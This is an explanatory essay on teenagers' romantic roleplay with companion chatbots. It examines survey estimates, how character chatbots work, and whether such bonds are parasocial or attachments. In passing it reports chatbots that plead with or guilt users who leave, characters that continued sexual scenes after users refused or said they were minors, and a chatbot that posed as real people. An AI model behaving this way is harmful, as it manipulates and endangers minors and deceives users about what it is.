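# Teenagers' Romantic Roleplay with Chatbots

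## What romantic roleplay with a chatbot is and how many teenagers do it

In romantic roleplay with a chatbot, the user and the chatbot write a story together, with the chatbot playing a love interest for the user or for a character the user has invented. The user types dialogue or action, the chatbot replies in character, and the story continues for as long as the user keeps writing. Some teenagers (people aged 13 to 17) try it for an evening, and some return to the same character for months. They usually use a companion chatbot, a conversational AI system that a company designs, or a user adopts, for a continuing social relationship. Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT can also roleplay a love interest.

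Adults who write about romantic roleplay tend to see it as either a danger or a rehearsal for real life. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for families, recounts the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become emotionally attached to a companion chatbot. It recommends that nobody under 18 use such products. It also found that 39% of teenage users had applied social skills they practiced with a companion in real life. Neither is much evidence about romance in particular, because the suicide is a single case and the skills include things like starting a conversation or apologizing. Research on minors who play romantic stories is scarce, so writers often have to rely on studies of adults or of chatbot use in general.

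### How a chatbot plays a partner

The chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives, including a love story. A character description makes the model play a particular partner. This description is written in plain prose, can run from three lines to several pages, and gives the character's name, age, temperament, manner of speaking and often an opening scene. Each time the user sends a message, the app puts the description in front of the conversation, and the model writes a reply that the character might plausibly give. The same model can play a different character if it is given a different description.

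Platforms differ in how much users shape the characters they talk to. According to Common Sense Media's slides for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Character.AI users create characters or chat with existing ones, including fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures. Replika's makers market a single "friend" or "partner" whose appearance and personality the user adjusts. On Nomi, a user can keep several companions, each with its own backstory, and put them in a group chat.

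Suppose Mara, who is 16, describes a character named Theo for a chatbot to play. Theo is also 16, new at her school, shy, fond of birds, and likely to make bad jokes when nervous. She starts the scene by writing that it has begun to rain after the last class and she has forgotten her umbrella. The chatbot replies as Theo, who holds out his own umbrella, mumbles that it is really more of a hat, and asks whether she is going to the bus stop too. Mara writes that she is. She has written her own part in the scene and, through her description, shaped much of Theo's.

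If Theo had given a duller reply, such as saying he was late and hurrying off, Mara could have replaced it. Companion apps commonly have a button that discards a reply and generates another, and many let the user edit the character's words directly. The model works only from the text it is given, so once Mara has replaced the reply, the roleplay continues as if Theo had never hurried off. She could not undo a human classmate's response this way.

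The text given to the model also has a maximum length, which engineers call the context window. In a story that runs for weeks, the early scenes no longer fit. Apps therefore keep notes outside the conversation, some written by the user and some generated by the software, and add them back in alongside the character description. If a note records the meeting in the rain, Theo can bring up the umbrella in March. Without that note, the model may just as fluently invent a first meeting in the cafeteria, and Mara has to correct it or go along. Common Sense Media, in the slides for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, objects that Nomi's long-term memory creates an illusion of a deepening relationship. That is a fair description of the software, which has only added to a file of notes, but how the software works doesn't show what has happened to the user in the meantime.

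### What counts as romantic roleplay

Asking a chatbot for dating advice is not romantic roleplay, although headline figures about teenagers, chatbots and romance often come from questions about such advice. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 people aged 9 to 17 by Thorn, a nonprofit that works on children's safety online. In the survey, 31% had used chatbots or companions to talk or get advice about romantic feelings or relationships. That figure doesn't measure how many had a romance with the chatbot itself. Some teenagers also use chatbots to communicate with a person they like. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 16-year-old girl in Brazil who had ChatGPT answer a boy's messages for her because she liked him so much that she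 could not talk to him properly.

Confiding in an assistant differs from roleplay because it involves no character or story. A teenager might tell a chatbot about a bad day and get a sympathetic answer. This sort of contact is very common, but it can have little emotional effect. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) reports a survey of 303 adolescents at five secondary schools in Flanders in August and September 2023, only months after Snapchat had added My AI, a chatbot built for social purposes, to its app. Of these students, 69.8% had sent it something. Those users rated how often they had certain feelings after chatting with it, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). They averaged 2.04 for feeling enthusiastic, interested, inspired or happy, and 1.58 for negative feelings such as distress. Confiding becomes romantic roleplay if the user starts to address the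 assistant as a boyfriend and it replies as one, even if the company didn't design the product for that.

Romantic roleplay falls between reading a romance novel and writing one. In a novel, the hero courts the heroine, not the reader, who cannot change a word. A teenager who writes her own love story decides everything the hero says. In roleplay, Mara fully controls her own side and largely steers Theo's, but she doesn't know what his next line will be. The definition deliberately includes both users who play themselves, with their own names and events from their own lives, and users who write for an invented character, such as a duchess. These may be quite different activities. A user who writes for a duchess is closer to a novelist and might not think of herself as being in a relationship.

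Romantic roleplay also differs from a fake profile, where a person poses online as a suitor and the victim believes in him. Mara knows Theo is fictional because she wrote him, though she might not be able to tell from his messages alone. Vanhoffelen and colleagues mention an online guessing game, "Human or Not?", in which 40% of 1.5 million participants mistook a chatbot for a human. A character that claims to be a real person can therefore mislead, and Common Sense Media reports in the slides for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* that Meta's chatbot has pretended to be real people. A teenager who believes such a claim is deceived, as with a fake profile, so these cases tell us little about teenagers who know they are playing.

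### Surveys that asked about romance

Two large US surveys of teenagers have included a question about romance. Robb and Mann's is the better one for estimating how many teenagers engage in romantic roleplay with chatbots. The research organization NORC interviewed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between April 30 and May 14, 2025. Of these, 719 came from a panel that NORC recruits by randomly selecting households, and 341 came from a commercial panel that people choose to join. NORC weighted the combined sample to match the US teenage population.

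Respondents first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want." The definition included ChatGPT or Claude when someone uses them as companions, and excluded homework helpers. 72% had used a companion at least once, 52% did so at least a few times a month, and 13% did so daily. The 72% is probably a little high because, as Robb and Mann concede, some respondents may have counted ordinary use of ChatGPT despite the definition.

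The question that matters here came next: "Which of the following describes how you use or view AI companions?" Respondents could tick several answers. Some 46% ticked a tool or program. A third (33%) ticked at least one of five social uses:

- conversation or social practice, 18%
- emotional or mental health support, 12%
- role-playing or imaginative scenarios, 12%
- a friend or best friend, 9%
- romantic or flirtatious interactions, 8%

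That last figure is the best available estimate of how many US teenagers use chatbots romantically, but it rests on about 85 respondents who reported doing so. The survey's overall margin of error is 4.2 percentage points. For an answer this uncommon, the margin is about 2.3 points, so the true share is plausibly between 6% and 10%. That range does not account for teenagers who did not want to admit it.

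A second 8% figure in the same survey causes confusion. Robb and Mann asked the 758 teenagers who had used companions whether they had applied particular skills in real life after practicing them with a companion, and 8% chose romantic interactions. That is 8% of users, or just under 6% of all teenagers, and it leaves out those who flirted with a chatbot but never used what they practiced with a person.

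The first 8% is not an exact count of romantic roleplay either. "Romantic or flirtatious interactions" would include a single joking compliment to ChatGPT. A boy who has spent a month on a love story with an anime character, however, might tick role-playing and leave the romantic box empty because he thinks of it as a story. Robb and Mann do not report how many teenagers ticked both boxes, and the published figures don't show whether the overcount or the undercount is larger. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which announced the results, described companion use as "mainstream teen behavior." That is true of having tried a companion, but only about one teenager in twelve reported romantic use, which would be about 80 students in a high school of 1,000.

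The other survey produced a much higher figure. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit concerned with civil rights and technology, surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12. Of these, 19% reported that they "or a friend of theirs" had back-and-forth conversations with AI during the 2024–25 school year "to have a romantic relationship." The figure therefore doesn't show how many students had such conversations themselves.

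Accounts of the survey don't always make clear that its question covered a student's friends as well as the student. The Center for Democracy & Technology's press release, *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, mentions the friend in parentheses. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) widens "a friend" to someone the student knows. Landymore's *An Astonishing Proportion of High Schoolers Have Had a “Romantic Relationship” With an AI* gives the correct wording in the article but leaves the friend out of the headline.

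Asking students whether they or a friend have had a romance with a chatbot can produce a much higher figure than asking only about themselves. Suppose 600 students form 100 separate groups of six friends, and one student in each of 19 groups has had such a romance. All six members of those groups can truthfully answer yes, which makes 114 students, or 19%, although only 19 students, or about 3%, have had one themselves.

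The calculation can be done more generally. Let *p* be the share of students who have had such a romance, and let each answer cover the respondent and *k* friends. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of these *k* + 1 people has had one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* + 1 times. The chance of a yes is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* + 1) = 0.19.

With five friends, *p* is about 3.5%, and with ten it is about 2%. These estimates assume that every respondent has the same number of friends in mind, that friends are no more alike than strangers, that everyone knows about their friends' chatbot romances, and that everyone answers truthfully. The third assumption is the least believable, because 15-year-olds tend to keep such romances secret. The table shows how the estimates change if respondents know about only half of their friends' romances.

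| Friends each answer covers | Share of individuals, if respondents know of every case | Share of individuals, if they know of half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 3.5% |

The estimate also rises if friends tend to behave alike. If three members of each of those 19 groups had had a chatbot romance instead of one, the survey would still show 19%, but the true share would be 9.5%. Rumor lowers the estimate, because a student who answers yes because of a joke about a friend adds a case that does not exist. Under reasonable assumptions, the 19% is compatible with a true share of about 2% to about 10% of students, which includes Robb and Mann's 8%. The two surveys are therefore consistent, but they support each other only weakly, because so wide a range would fit many different results and because a "romantic relationship" is more serious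 to admit to than a "flirtatious interaction."

Laird and colleagues also report that students were more likely to say yes if their school used AI in more ways: 9% did where the school used it in few ways or none, 16% where it used it in some, and 32% where it used it in many. They treat this as a sign that risk rises with use in school, and they may be right. But students at schools that use AI more may also hear more about what their friends do with it. Because the question includes friends, more students could then say yes even if romances were no more common.

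Both surveys describe the period before November 2025, when Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat.

### Surveys of roleplay and companionship

Other surveys have larger or more recent samples, but their questions are less directly about romance. The highest figures for roleplay come from Bickham and colleagues at the Digital Wellness Lab of Boston Children's Hospital, who surveyed 1,010 teenagers in the United States, 928 in Brazil and 1,076 in France between November 13 and December 31, 2025. The share who said they used chatbots to roleplay often or almost always was 31% in the United States, 44% in Brazil and 17% in France. In the US sample, it was 40% among boys and 23% among girls.

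The roleplay item in the questionnaire appended to the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) reads "Roleplay scenarios (e.g., simulate conversations or practice speaking)." A teenager who rehearses a job interview or practices Spanish would therefore count toward the 40%. The item doesn't mention love or fiction, and it is closer to what Robb and Mann call conversation or social practice (18%) than to their role-playing category (12%).

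The sample also pushes the figures up. Only teenagers who had already used a chatbot could take part, and all of them came from a commercial survey panel, so the percentages don't represent teenagers in general. Google sponsored the study, and the study's lead researcher had done paid consulting for the company, according to the questionnaire's consent form.

Other questions in the same survey come closer to measuring a bond. Among US teenagers who used chatbots daily, 49% agreed that they had developed a close relationship with the chatbot they used most, compared with 17% of those who used chatbots less often. One 13-year-old American girl wrote that AI was her new best friend, mother, sister, father, brother, partner and teacher. It is unclear whether she meant "partner" romantically. "Close relationship" is also ambiguous, since it could describe a bond with a friend, a tutor or a romantic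 partner.

The evidence is mixed on whether boys or girls do more of this. Bickham and colleagues found US boys ahead on nearly every measure, including daily use (42% against 30%) and socializing with chatbots for companionship (39% against 24%). Robb and Mann found girls slightly more likely to have tried an AI companion, with 25% of girls and 31% of boys never having done so. Vanhoffelen and colleagues found no significant difference between Flemish boys and girls in the use of My AI. The Pew Research Center's survey of February 2026, as cited by Bickham and colleagues, found boys 11% more likely than girls to expect AI to have a positive effect on them, though this measures attitudes rather than use. Neither Robb and Mann nor Laird and colleagues report romantic use separately for boys and girls, and there are no figures to support the popular picture of either a lonely boy with a chatbot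 girlfriend or a girl absorbed in a vampire romance.

Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Brazil's 44% for frequent roleplay is more than double France's 17%, and Brazilian respondents also used chatbots more in general, with 46% using them daily against about 20% of the French. But more than half of the Brazilian sample attended private schools and 58% lived in a major capital, while 35% of the French sample lived in country villages. The panel company also recruited differently in each market. Some of the gap probably reflects real enthusiasm in Brazil, but differences in who answered the survey also account for part of it.

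The broadest survey is an online one that Gallup carried out with the Digital Wellness Lab and published in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the sample as more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, while *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper's summary, gives the exact number as 15,925. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion, compared with 82% who had used it to look up information and 68% who had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a companion also reported more loneliness. Among those with an AI companion, almost half of Australians rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of Poles.

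Another survey found nearly the same share. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on research by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion. Most of those who had one said they opened up to it more readily than to certain friends or family members.

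These thirds and Robb and Mann's 33% for social use don't show that a third of the world's teenagers have an AI companion, because the surveys differ in whom and what they counted. Gallup's respondents and Young Life's young adults both include adults up to 22, while Robb and Mann's 33% is a total across five uses, the largest of which is practicing conversation. None of the three figures measures romance. In Robb and Mann's survey, where the comparison is possible, romantic or flirtatious use is about a quarter of social use. It is unknown whether that ratio holds in Poland or Brazil.

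### What no survey has measured

The most important missing number is how long a romance with a chatbot lasts. Robb and Mann asked about use without specifying a period, and Laird and colleagues asked whether it had happened during the school year. A girl who flirted with a vampire character for one evening would give the same answers to both questions as a girl who has written to the same chatbot boyfriend every night since September. Bickham and colleagues asked when respondents first used a chatbot and how often they talk to companions, but a teenager who talks to a companion every day for a year may go through thirty different characters.

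The number of teenagers in a chatbot romance at any given time depends on how long the romances last. Suppose 80 students in a school of 1,000 each have one during a year, spread evenly over the year. If a romance typically lasts a week, one or two students are having one in any given week. If it typically lasts six months, about 40 are. The yearly figure is 8% in both cases, but adults would be dealing with a passing amusement if the romances lasted a week and with a fair part of many students' adolescence if they lasted six months.

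These surveys also do not show whether teenagers play themselves or an invented character, how old the character is supposed to be, how often the story turns sexual, how long sessions last, or whether romantic users also date people. Robb and Mann call for research on which platforms teenagers use, how long and intense the sessions are, and what the conversations contain. Because respondents answered each survey only once, the surveys can't show whether the teenagers who were flirting with a chatbot in May 2025 were still doing so by the summer.

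## Whether a bond with a chatbot is parasocial

Many adults would call Mara's bond with Theo parasocial, a word that first described how audiences feel about broadcasters. Smithsonian Magazine's *Feel a Connection to a Celebrity You've Never Met?* reports that the Cambridge Dictionary extended its definition of the word to relationships with AI in September 2025. The dictionary then made it the word of the year, as the University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025) announced. But researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to use the word this way. The dispute matters because calling a chatbot bond parasocial implies that seventy years of research on one-sided bonds with media figures applies to it.

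### What Horton and Wohl meant by a one-sided relationship

The term "parasocial" comes from Horton and Wohl (1956), who wanted to explain in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* why people felt they knew the performers on radio and television. According to AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction*, they observed these performers rather than running experiments. A television host might, for example, look into the camera, say good evening and pause as though someone might answer. A viewer at home might answer, but the host can't hear her and carries on with the show.

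Horton and Wohl called such an encounter "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development." Schramm explains in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* that it is one-sided because the performer's actions reach the viewer but the viewer's reactions don't reach the performer. It is non-dialectical because nothing the host says depends on what this viewer has just said. Mutual development is impossible for the same reason, so the relationship can only have what Horton and Wohl called "growth without development." After two years the viewer may know the host's jokes and moods, but the host has learned nothing about her, so they can't work out together what they expect of each other.

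Their point about control applies to what happens on the screen, which the performer decides. Erickson, Harrison and Dal Cin (2018) seem to contradict it in *Toward a Multi-Dimensional Model of Adolescent Romantic Parasocial Attachment*, where they write that the audience member has complete control and can intensify or end the relationship at any time without fear of rejection. That is true of how much the viewer watches and how much she daydreams about it afterwards.

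Researchers call it parasocial interaction when a person feels, during a single encounter, that they are dealing directly with a media figure who cannot know they are there. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that continues between encounters, as when a viewer misses a newscaster who is on vacation. If the person experiences that bond as a crush or as love, it is a parasocial romance.

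Parasocial interaction and a lasting parasocial bond require different questionnaires. To measure parasocial interaction, Hartmann and Goldhoorn (2011) had viewers watch a clip and then rate how much they had felt that the performer was aware of them, knew they were there and reacted to what they did. An older scale by Rubin, Perse and Powell (1985) has 20 statements about a favorite newscaster, such as that he is like an old friend. It is called the Parasocial Interaction Scale, but most of it concerns the lasting bond. Erickson and colleagues note that a scale by Tukachinsky (2010) includes a separate measure of parasocial love.

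Hartmann and Goldhoorn's questions don't work as intended if the performer is a chatbot. Their scale measures the strength of an illusion, which a viewer reports when she agrees that the newscaster reacted to her. If Mara agrees that Theo reacted to what she wrote, she is reporting something that happened. In *Are Measures of Children's Parasocial Relationships Ready for Conversational AI?*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2025) ask more generally whether the measures used with children suit conversational AI.

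### The argument that chatbot bonds are parasocial

The usual argument for the label is short:

1. A bond is parasocial if the partner neither knows nor cares about the person.
2. A chatbot neither knows nor cares about its user.
3. A user's bond with a chatbot is therefore parasocial.

*AI Has Supercharged the Parasocial Relationship Problem*, an opinion piece in The European Conservative, bluntly compares attachment to a chatbot with seriously believing that the singer Harry Styles might fall in love with you, on the grounds that AI "has no awareness of your existence."

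The definition in the first line is too broad because it also covers ordinary unrequited crushes. Suppose Mara has a crush on a boy two rows ahead of her who has never learned her name. He neither knows nor cares about her, but she could speak to him tomorrow and he could answer. Horton and Wohl were describing communication that went only one way, from a performer who had a mind and might well have cared about the viewer if the two had met. A bond with a chatbot is nearly the reverse, because messages pass freely in both directions but the chatbot may not have a mind.

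The second line is about whether anybody is there. The software knows things about Mara in a thin sense, because her name and the rainy afternoon are in its notes and affect its next reply. An actor has no such notes on each of his viewers. But people who say that a chatbot doesn't know or care usually mean that it has no awareness or feelings. O'Driscoll and Dechant (2026) call chatbots "Social Zombies," hollow mimics of sentient beings.

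Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, replies that nobody can be certain about any other mind, even a human one, and asks why it should matter what a partner is made of if the exchange works the same way. The first point is weaker than it seems, because evidence can be good without making us certain. Mara can't be certain that her classmates have feelings, but they have brains like hers and grew up as she did, which is good evidence that they do. Theo saying that he missed her is poor evidence, because a model that has learned from many love stories would write that line whether or not it felt anything. It is therefore reasonable to think that the chatbot doesn't care about her, though this isn't proven.

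A chatbot probably doesn't care about the teenager, but that isn't enough to make the bond parasocial.

### The objection that a chatbot answers

Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, argues that a chatbot violates each of Horton and Wohl's criteria for a parasocial relationship. The exchange isn't one-sided, since each message depends on the one before. The chatbot doesn't control it alone, since the user writes half the text. Many chatbots adapt to their users, so both sides develop. Users also put in effort and feel responsible for the chatbot's continued existence, whereas Horton and Wohl thought the viewer's intimacy carried no obligation.

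Chatbots answer their users, so the bond is not parasocial in the literal sense. A television performer, by contrast, does not change a scene because one viewer finds it dull. Banks goes further and calls the relation reciprocal, meaning only that each side's actions depend on the other's. A chess program also meets this definition. Banks concedes that the definition is minimal and defends it for that reason, because it makes no assumptions about minds or intentions. It is a sensible definition for studying how conversations unfold, but it is of little help to a parent who wants to know whether anyone returns their daughter's affection.

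Banks is right that Horton and Wohl's description of control doesn't fit, but the chatbot isn't an equal partner either. Mara can delete a line of Theo's and have the software write another, and the company can change the model overnight. The user and the company now have the control that the performer used to have, and neither has to negotiate with Theo.

Banks's argument is weakest when applied to fiction. Banks argues that chatbots don't necessarily take on fictional personas and that the user isn't living vicariously in a narrated world. That is correct for someone who talks to an assistant about her day, but in romantic roleplay the persona is fictional and the user does enter a narrated world. The exchange between user and software is real, as Banks says, but Mara's tender feelings are for a fictional character, a shy boy who likes birds. Her bond with him has a good deal in common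 with a reader's bond with a character in a novel.

### A responsive present, a shared past and a social other

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) propose three features that make an exchange with a chatbot feel mutual, rather than choosing between "parasocial" and "social".

Contingent communication means that the chatbot responds to what the user has just written. If Mara writes that she failed a test, Theo responds to the test. Relational continuity is the user's sense that earlier conversations are still part of the relationship. It depends on the software's notes and on small habits, such as a character's favorite emojis. One user in the study sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Perceived subjectivity is the impression that there is someone there, with a name, a temperament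 and preferences. The researchers claim only that users can perceive the chatbot as a subject and act accordingly, not that it has feelings.

In their account, these together produce perceived reciprocity, the experience of a relationship that goes both ways. Earlier technologies offered only some of these elements. A character in a novel can have a richer personality than any chatbot's but can't reply to a reader. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what people typed, could reply but had no lasting biography or shared history with its users.

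The account is based on posts from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities and searched them for words related to attachment, distress, overuse and similar topics, which left 9,884. They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, based on stated ages and mentions of school, parents and exams. This left 6,511 posts, or 5,608 after the researchers removed duplicates, deleted posts and very short ones. They used the same model to pick out passages, and a program to discard any that didn't match the original word for word. This produced 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors.

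Software then grouped the quotations by similarity of meaning, though it could not place 38% of them in any group. Two of the researchers read through the resulting topics, kept 53 and arranged them under seven themes, such as constant availability, roleplay and platform dependence. They did this together, so the study did not measure whether two people working separately would have reached the same groupings.

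The most obvious weakness is that nobody verified the ages. The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 posts and report an accuracy of 91%. Based on their other figures, about 311 of these posts were labeled as teenage, and the classifier found 230 of them and wrongly added 11. It therefore flagged 24% of the test posts as teenage, compared with 66% of the posts in the study. If its error rates were the same in both, teenagers must have written nearly 90% of the posts that passed the keyword search. That may be true, or the classifier may have been less accurate on these posts than on the test set.

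Selection is a bigger problem for judging what is typical. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, and they told the model to prioritize passages about dependence, loneliness and difficulty stopping. A teenager who enjoyed a vampire romance for a month and lost interest had little reason to post and was unlikely to be included. The researchers acknowledge that the study can't show how common any experience is or what caused it. It also covers companions other than lovers, such as friends, parents and therapists. The three features are an interpretation the researchers reached after reading the posts. Nobody in the study rated how reciprocal a chatbot felt, and the researchers leave it to later work to test whether that feeling predicts attachment or distress.

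### Whether it counts as a close relationship

A relationship can be two-way without being close, as with a regular customer and a barista. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) therefore applies a stricter test from relationship science, the branch of psychology that studies couples, families and friends. In that field, two parties have a relationship if each influences the other, which is easily true of a chatbot and its user. The relationship is close only if that influence is also strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting.

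Chatbot use can be frequent enough for a relationship. In one survey that Smith and colleagues cite, 19 Replika users averaged between two and three hours a day with it. It can plausibly last long enough too, since 92 users of companion chatbots in another survey had been in their current relationship for an average of 5.94 months. These people were volunteers who were still using the product, so the average leaves out those who quit early, and neither figure is specific to teenagers. The interactions are only partly diverse. Among 66 Replika users, almost all named several topics they regularly discussed, from science to sex, but every shared activity was a conversation, whereas a couple can also cook dinner or look after a child.

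Only the chatbot meets the criterion of strong influence. Some Replika users changed their habits on the chatbot's advice, but a user changes only what the chatbot writes to her, not the underlying model. In July 2025, Smith and colleagues also listed poor memory as a limit, which they expected technology to overcome soon. They consider mutuality the greatest difference, because a chatbot can affect its user in many ways but she doesn't substantially change it. It also has no tangible needs for her to attend to. In human couples, giving something up for a partner can be satisfying in itself and improve the relationship. When Mara writes that she gives Theo her last sandwich, she doesn't actually give anything up.

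They conclude that chatbots meet some but not all of the criteria for a close relationship. This seems right, since a chatbot answers but has nothing at stake. It is also more informative than calling the bond "parasocial" or "social," because it identifies what is missing.

### Some hard cases

The definitions give different verdicts when some features are present and others are absent.

| Case | Answers the person's own words | Keeps a shared past | Seems to be someone | Knows and cares about the person |
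|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television heartthrob | No | No | Yes | No |
| Singer whose staff answer fan mail | The staff do | Perhaps, in a file | Yes | The singer does not |
| Scripted dating game | Only a choice of prepared lines | Within the game | Yes | No |
| Chatbot without memory | Yes | Within one conversation | Yes | Probably not |
| Chatbot with notes | Yes | As far as the notes go | Yes | Probably not |
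| Chatbot with experiences | Yes | As far as the notes go | Yes | Possibly |

A reply in someone's name doesn't make the bond with that person mutual. Suppose a girl writes to a singer about her grandmother's death, and an assistant sends a kind reply over the singer's signature. The girl has received a real answer to her own words, but her bond with the singer is still one-sided, because the singer has never heard of her. The language model writes Theo's replies much as the assistant wrote the singer's, but Theo consists only of his description and those replies. The singer exists apart from the letters and could have read the girl's, whereas there is no separate Theo who is ignoring Mara.

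A scripted dating game is closer to television. The player picks one of three lines, and the character reacts. Ten such choices would create 59,049 routes if no branches rejoined, so the writers let most branches rejoin. Each reply depends on the player's choice, so the game arguably meets Banks's minimal definition of reciprocity. But everyone who picks the same lines gets the same romance, which the writers finished before anyone played. Horton and Wohl's phrase "controlled by the performer" describes this well if the writers are treated as the performer.

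A chatbot with no memory of past conversations still answers Mara as responsively as any other while they are talking. Those answers are real, so the encounter isn't parasocial. But when she returns the next day, she remembers yesterday's kiss and the chatbot has no record of it. The bond that lasts from one day to the next exists only on her side, as a viewer's does. People can still have strong feelings during a conversation that the chatbot won't remember. According to Smith and colleagues, people who used ELIZA felt that it truly understood them, and some asked for time alone with it.

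If a chatbot did have experiences, that would undermine the claim that it can't care, but it would not show that Theo loves Mara. The model might feel something unrelated to the lines it was writing, as an actor in a love scene can, or feel something about the conversation without caring about her. If it did care, her bond would no longer be one-sided in the sense that worries most people, although every message on her screen could be exactly the same. Researchers therefore can't apply a definition that depends on the partner's inner life by questioning users or reading their chats, though they can use these methods to apply one that depends on whether the partner answers.

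### Why a teenager can feel guilty towards software

One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. Another described a character who acted upset when told the user would be away for a while. The researchers paraphrased all quotations to protect the writers' anonymity.

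A teenager can know that a chatbot is a machine and still feel guilty toward it, because guilt often doesn't require the belief that one has harmed somebody. People flinch at a film monster they know is a costume because they react to what they see before they reason about it. Guilt can work similarly. When someone who has been affectionate for weeks says that he is hurt, the usual response is to feel responsible. As Namvarpour and colleagues note, earlier research found that people apply familiar social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines. A television character can't prompt this guilt in the same way, since he can't respond to the viewer going out with someone else.

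Roleplay adds its own source of guilt. Mara may have written a promise to Theo that she would always come back. She made it inside a story, but she chose the words, and breaking it may feel like acting against the sort of person she wants to be. This guilt is partly about herself and doesn't depend on what Theo is. It is also different from guilt about using a chatbot at all. The largest theme in the study, with 1,730 posts, combines guilt with stigma, trouble at school, excessive screen time and loss of control, so that number doesn't measure how many users felt they had wronged a chatbot.

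If this explanation is right, a notice that the character isn't a real person will do little to reduce the guilt, because the user already knows that. Changing what the character says should do more, because it removes the plea that prompts the guilt. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companions not express jealousy, neediness or distress when users leave, but they haven't tested this change.

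### Which older findings carry over

Research on media figures still applies to the parts of a bond that don't depend on a reply. It shows that people can feel close to someone who has never heard of them, and that the feeling can last between encounters. Erickson and colleagues argue that a strong crush on a media figure is a common part of adolescence and not a sign of illness. Teenagers who can fall for a character on a screen can presumably also fall for one who writes back. They probably idealize chatbot characters too, since Mara can make Theo as charming as she likes.

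Findings that depend on the media figure not responding don't apply to chatbots. The most important of these concerns safety. Erickson and colleagues describe parasocial romance as a way to explore with minimal sexual, social or emotional risk, which is plausible for a poster on a bedroom wall because it can't make an advance. Chatbots can, and some users in the Reddit study reported that characters continued sexual scenes after the users had refused or said they were underage. Leaving may also be harder than it is for a viewer who switches off, if the character pleads with the user to stay. Scores on scales with items about whether the figure reacted to the viewer also can't be reliably compared between performers and chatbots.

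Studies of human couples don't necessarily apply to chatbots, even if the bond isn't called parasocial. Couples may benefit from settling a quarrel because both partners had something to lose, so it would be a mistake to expect the same benefit from a quarrel with Theo. Banks fears that the word "parasocial" leads researchers to measure the wrong things and makes users' experiences seem invalid. The first worry is well founded. The second is a reason to use the word carefully, but it isn't evidence that the bond is mutual. A teenager's feelings for a chatbot can be real even if the chatbot has none for her, just as a fan's feelings for a celebrity can be.

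## Whether a teenager can be attached to a chatbot

Suppose Mara fails a test and tells Theo before anyone in her family. Most people would say she is attached to him, meaning that she is fond of him and would miss him. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for a bond in which one person relies on another to feel safe, and Mara could be very fond of Theo without having that kind of bond. The distinction matters because someone who loses an attachment figure loses a source of security as well as a pleasure.

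### What Bowlby and Ainsworth meant by attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why young children cling to particular adults. He proposed that children have an inborn system for keeping track of whether a protective adult is within reach. If the adult goes too far away or something alarms the child, she cries, follows or clings until she feels safe again. Fatigue, illness, pain and hunger can also trigger the system. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, point out that a distressed user at three in the morning is both tired and alone.

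Attachment has four marks:

- seeking closeness to the figure
- turning to the figure for comfort in distress, which makes the figure a "safe haven"
- using the figure as a "secure base" from which to explore
- distress at an unwanted separation

A toddler at a playground can show all four marks of attachment within ten minutes. She checks that her father is on the bench, wanders off to the slide, runs back when a dog barks, and cries if he walks away. The secure base is the least obvious mark because it shows in how far she goes from him, and she is braver on the slide because he is there.

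Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who worked with Bowlby, treated attachment as one kind of affectional bond. An affectional bond is a lasting, emotionally important bond with a particular person whom nobody else can replace. People want contact with that person and suffer when they lose it. In Ainsworth's account, the bond is an attachment only if they also look to that person for security. A girl who badly misses an old teammate but would never think of calling her in a crisis has an affectional bond with her, but not an attachment.

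### How attachment changes in adolescence

Parents usually serve all four functions for a small child. During adolescence, the functions gradually pass to peers. Teenagers tend to prefer their friends' company first and later start taking their troubles to friends, while parents often remain the secure base until adulthood. A romantic partner may eventually serve all four functions, but that normally takes a long relationship, which few 15-year-olds have had. Khan and Blagrove cite research in which adolescents distinguished the people they turned to for security from the people they merely spent time with.

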